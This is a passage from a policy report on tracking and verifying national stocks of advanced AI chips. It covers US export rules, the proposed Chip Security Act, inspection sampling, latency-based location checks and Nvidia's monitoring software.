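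The United States can require companies to hand over some of these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, already receives reports from foundries abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, under a January 2025 rule, some chip designers must give information to the foundry, which passes it to BIS. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department demand information from companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence. The Congressional Budget Office expects those companies to have the information readily available (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

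Importing countries can collect records too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An auditor could compare those two figures to find buyers with far more chips than they could power, like the Thai company in the Supermicro case.

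### Sharing totals without naming customers

Companies don't want rivals or foreign governments to see their customer lists. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how to check chip factories, suggests using neutral third parties and privacy-preserving methods of sharing data. In the simplest arrangement, an independent auditor would read the lists and give the verifier only national totals.

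Vendors could also calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. In one standard method, each vendor splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the true number, keeps one piece and sends the others to its rivals. Each vendor then adds up the pieces it holds and reports only that subtotal. In this hypothetical example, the figures are in thousands of chips:

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True figure |
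|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 120 | 640 | −260 | 500 |
| Vendor B | −75 | 210 | 165 | 300 |
| Vendor C | 410 | −330 | 120 | 200 |
| Subtotal given to the verifier | 455 | 520 | 25 | 1,000 |

The verifier learns that the three vendors sold a million chips but not how many each one sold. A vendor could still enter a false figure, so an auditor would have to check each input against the vendor's accounts. The method also gives little privacy to a company as dominant as Nvidia, because its own sales would make up most of the total.

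### Following each chip from factory to destruction

Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties want a register that follows each chip for its whole life. The factory would enter the chip's identifier, and later owners would record each sale, border crossing and installation. The last entry would confirm the chip's destruction. This unbroken record, called a chain of custody, would replace every estimate in the balance with a count.

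Without a destruction record, a government could declare old chips scrapped and move them to a secret site. The A100s that China bought before the 2022 controls, for example, are old enough for such a claim to be believable.

Baker models his proposal on nuclear accounting, in which states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts on site. He focuses on inspecting AI chips to confirm that their built-in verification features are present and intact. His rough calculations suggest that these inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections states already accept. He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, since nuclear inspections began with only research reactors and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

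*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections of data centres and chip factories. At a data centre, inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and read any activity logs. At a factory, they could estimate the most chips it could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. They could also take sample chips off the production line to check for any features the treaty requires.

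Arms control offers precedents for these visits. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to conduct 18 inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when one state suspects another of violating it. Wasil and colleagues warn that a host could still hide hardware, falsify the logs or conceal a whole factory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites, which are hard to find, while only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would locate the chips once, at the factory or through a declaration and a visit, and then use cameras or features on the chips to make sure they stayed there.

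*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of finding hidden data centres from that of accounting for all the work done at known ones. A chip balance can't do either alone. For the second task, sensors could measure a data centre's power use, and secure computers could repeat part of its declared work to check the declaration. These checks would address the biggest limitation of supply data, which is that it can't reveal a secret training run on declared chips.

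| Proposal | What could start soon | What needs more research |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | A limited inspection system | Secure, private and affordable ways to check chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers | Location tracking and reporting built into chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most technical methods, which need years of work |
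| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and power sensors |

Only Scher and Thiergart estimate how long a particular device would take to develop. They think engineers could design and test a secure processor for monitoring AI chips in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

### Checking a register by random sample

Inspectors with a register wouldn't have to find every chip. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and they check *n* entries at random,

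chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on a register are missing, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is about the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million.

| Share missing | Missing chips in a register of 2 million | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 29 |
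| 1% | 20,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 |

If China hid 160,000 H100s, the chip balance would have only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm. But if those chips were on a register of 2 million, 36 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The result depends on sampling from a complete list of chips. If inspectors drew their sample from China's own declaration, they could find all 36 chips and learn nothing about the ones it left out. Only production records can supply the full list, but they omit chips from any factory that stays outside the system, and no number of checks will reveal those chips.

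Inspectors also have to choose the entries after the list is final. A vendor could first publish a hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry, and then reveal only the entries that inspectors pick. Travel is another difficulty, since 300 randomly chosen chips might be in 200 buildings. Checking 30 chips in each of ten buildings would be cheaper but less reliable, because missing chips tend to come from the same few sites.

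An inspector should switch the chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, because seeing a server isn't enough. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) ("Nvidia requires chip tracking for new partners in Southeast Asia") notes that US prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that replica servers were used to fool inspectors.

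A single missing chip is weak evidence of smuggling, because some chips will have failed or been sent for repair. Random sampling is more useful, because it can estimate how many are missing. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is about 6.7% of the seven million chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. If that share is right, a random check of 1,000 of the seven million would find about 67 missing. This would give a 90% interval of roughly 380,000 to 560,000 missing chips. The top of that interval is 1.5 times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times in Epoch AI's estimate.

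That survey alone would reduce the smallest reliably detectable omission for China from 1.5 million H100e to about 0.6 million, if all the missing chips had gone there. But some would be in storage or with other legal owners, so inspectors would have to investigate a portion of the missing chips before adding the rest to China's total.

### Checking locations from a distance

A chip's response time can also help to show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it. A reply from Shanghai, about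 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key, as Scher and Thiergart warn, and have another device in the permitted country answer in the chip's place.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) judges that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce this method within about a year. It is fairly cheap but can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using it as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video tours would cost less than visits, but a host could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

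### Law and company policy in December 2026

New US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

Companies based in the United States can receive chips in the first five countries without a licence if the sales appear in monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports are better evidence for an auditor than a licence, because they record transactions rather than permission to make them. But the list doesn't include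 serial numbers, so an inspector couldn't use the reports to check whether a particular chip was still at its reported destination.

The rule also covers rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group. A Chinese developer that wanted to rent 160,000 H100s without triggering the licence requirement would have to spread them across more than 200 unconnected sites, where they would be of little use for a single training run.

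Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so BIS should receive a large batch of applications by mid-February 2027. The applications could give BIS the first official evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

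The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Audits or signed statements may be enough. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee"), the March version did not require location-tracking technology but called for rules on reporting unauthorised moves and changes of end user.

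On 30 November, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds") explains that a program on the customer's servers sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. The software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia gave no deadline for installing it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties.

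| Measure | Data it would create | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Country licences | Buyers and approved quantities | Whether the chips arrived |
| Monthly reports | Models, quantities, dates and destinations | Serial numbers and later moves |
| Data-centre licences | Large Chinese rentals abroad | Rentals below the limit |
| Chip Security Act | Locations or inventories of exported chips | Chips made in China |
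| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and location of running chips | Chips whose owners don't run the software |

The Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4% of the seven million chips in Nvidia's October 2025 total. These GPUs are a poor sample, because smugglers are the customers least likely to have installed the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user before the November announcement. Nvidia tried and failed to account for all of Megaspeed's chips, which shows why the data would be valuable if the software covered every GPU.

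### Secrecy, feasibility and cost

The semiconductor industry's main US association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman it can track its chips") reports his account, but Nvidia has not confirmed it and never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to make its own tracking software compulsory is stronger evidence that the technology works, at least for customers who cooperate.

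Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be "construed as requiring" kill switches, which is weaker than forbidding them. Even a chip without a kill switch could have a flaw in its location software. Audits avoid that risk, but they cost more and happen less often.

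Trade secrecy is easier to deal with. A location check can show only a chip's general area, and an inspector who counts chips doesn't need to see the models running on them. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive as data centres.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running the Chip Security Act would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more staff. That is far less than the $14.5 billion of hardware in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, but it excludes what companies would spend on tracking chips. Ten people couldn't inspect many data centres. Avellar proposes letting BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet.

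### Closed factories and unregistered chips

A state may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation. Without a treaty, other countries would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and informants. The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

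Millions of chips went into use before any register existed. *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, from Head Topics, reports that companies in Singapore and some other countries could buy advanced chips without a US licence for more than two years. There are therefore no licence records for those sales. Vendors' old shipping lists could provide a starting inventory, which inspectors would have to check. Wasil and colleagues also suggest adding tracking devices to old chips or phasing them out.

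Chips that already exist when a register begins would become a smaller problem as total capacity grows. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will make up only about 6% of it after three years. But the chips that smugglers have already taken to China would remain there until they wore out.

Chinese production is the hardest problem, because it is growing and no allied company's register would include it. If China's stock of domestically made chips tripled from 904,000 H100e to 2.7 million, and the percentage error in the estimate stayed the same, China could hide about 1.6 million H100e within that error alone. That is more than the errors in all three terms allowed at the end of 2025, so even a perfect record of every foreign chip would leave an auditor no better off than before.

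Records from outside China could still put an upper limit on how many AI chips Chinese factories make. Foreign companies know how many lithography machines they have sold to those factories. Another bill in the defence package would require the companies to get US permission to service restricted machines, which could reveal the ones still running. The limit would be loose, though, because the same machines also make phone processors. To find out the actual number of AI chips, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories or see their production records.
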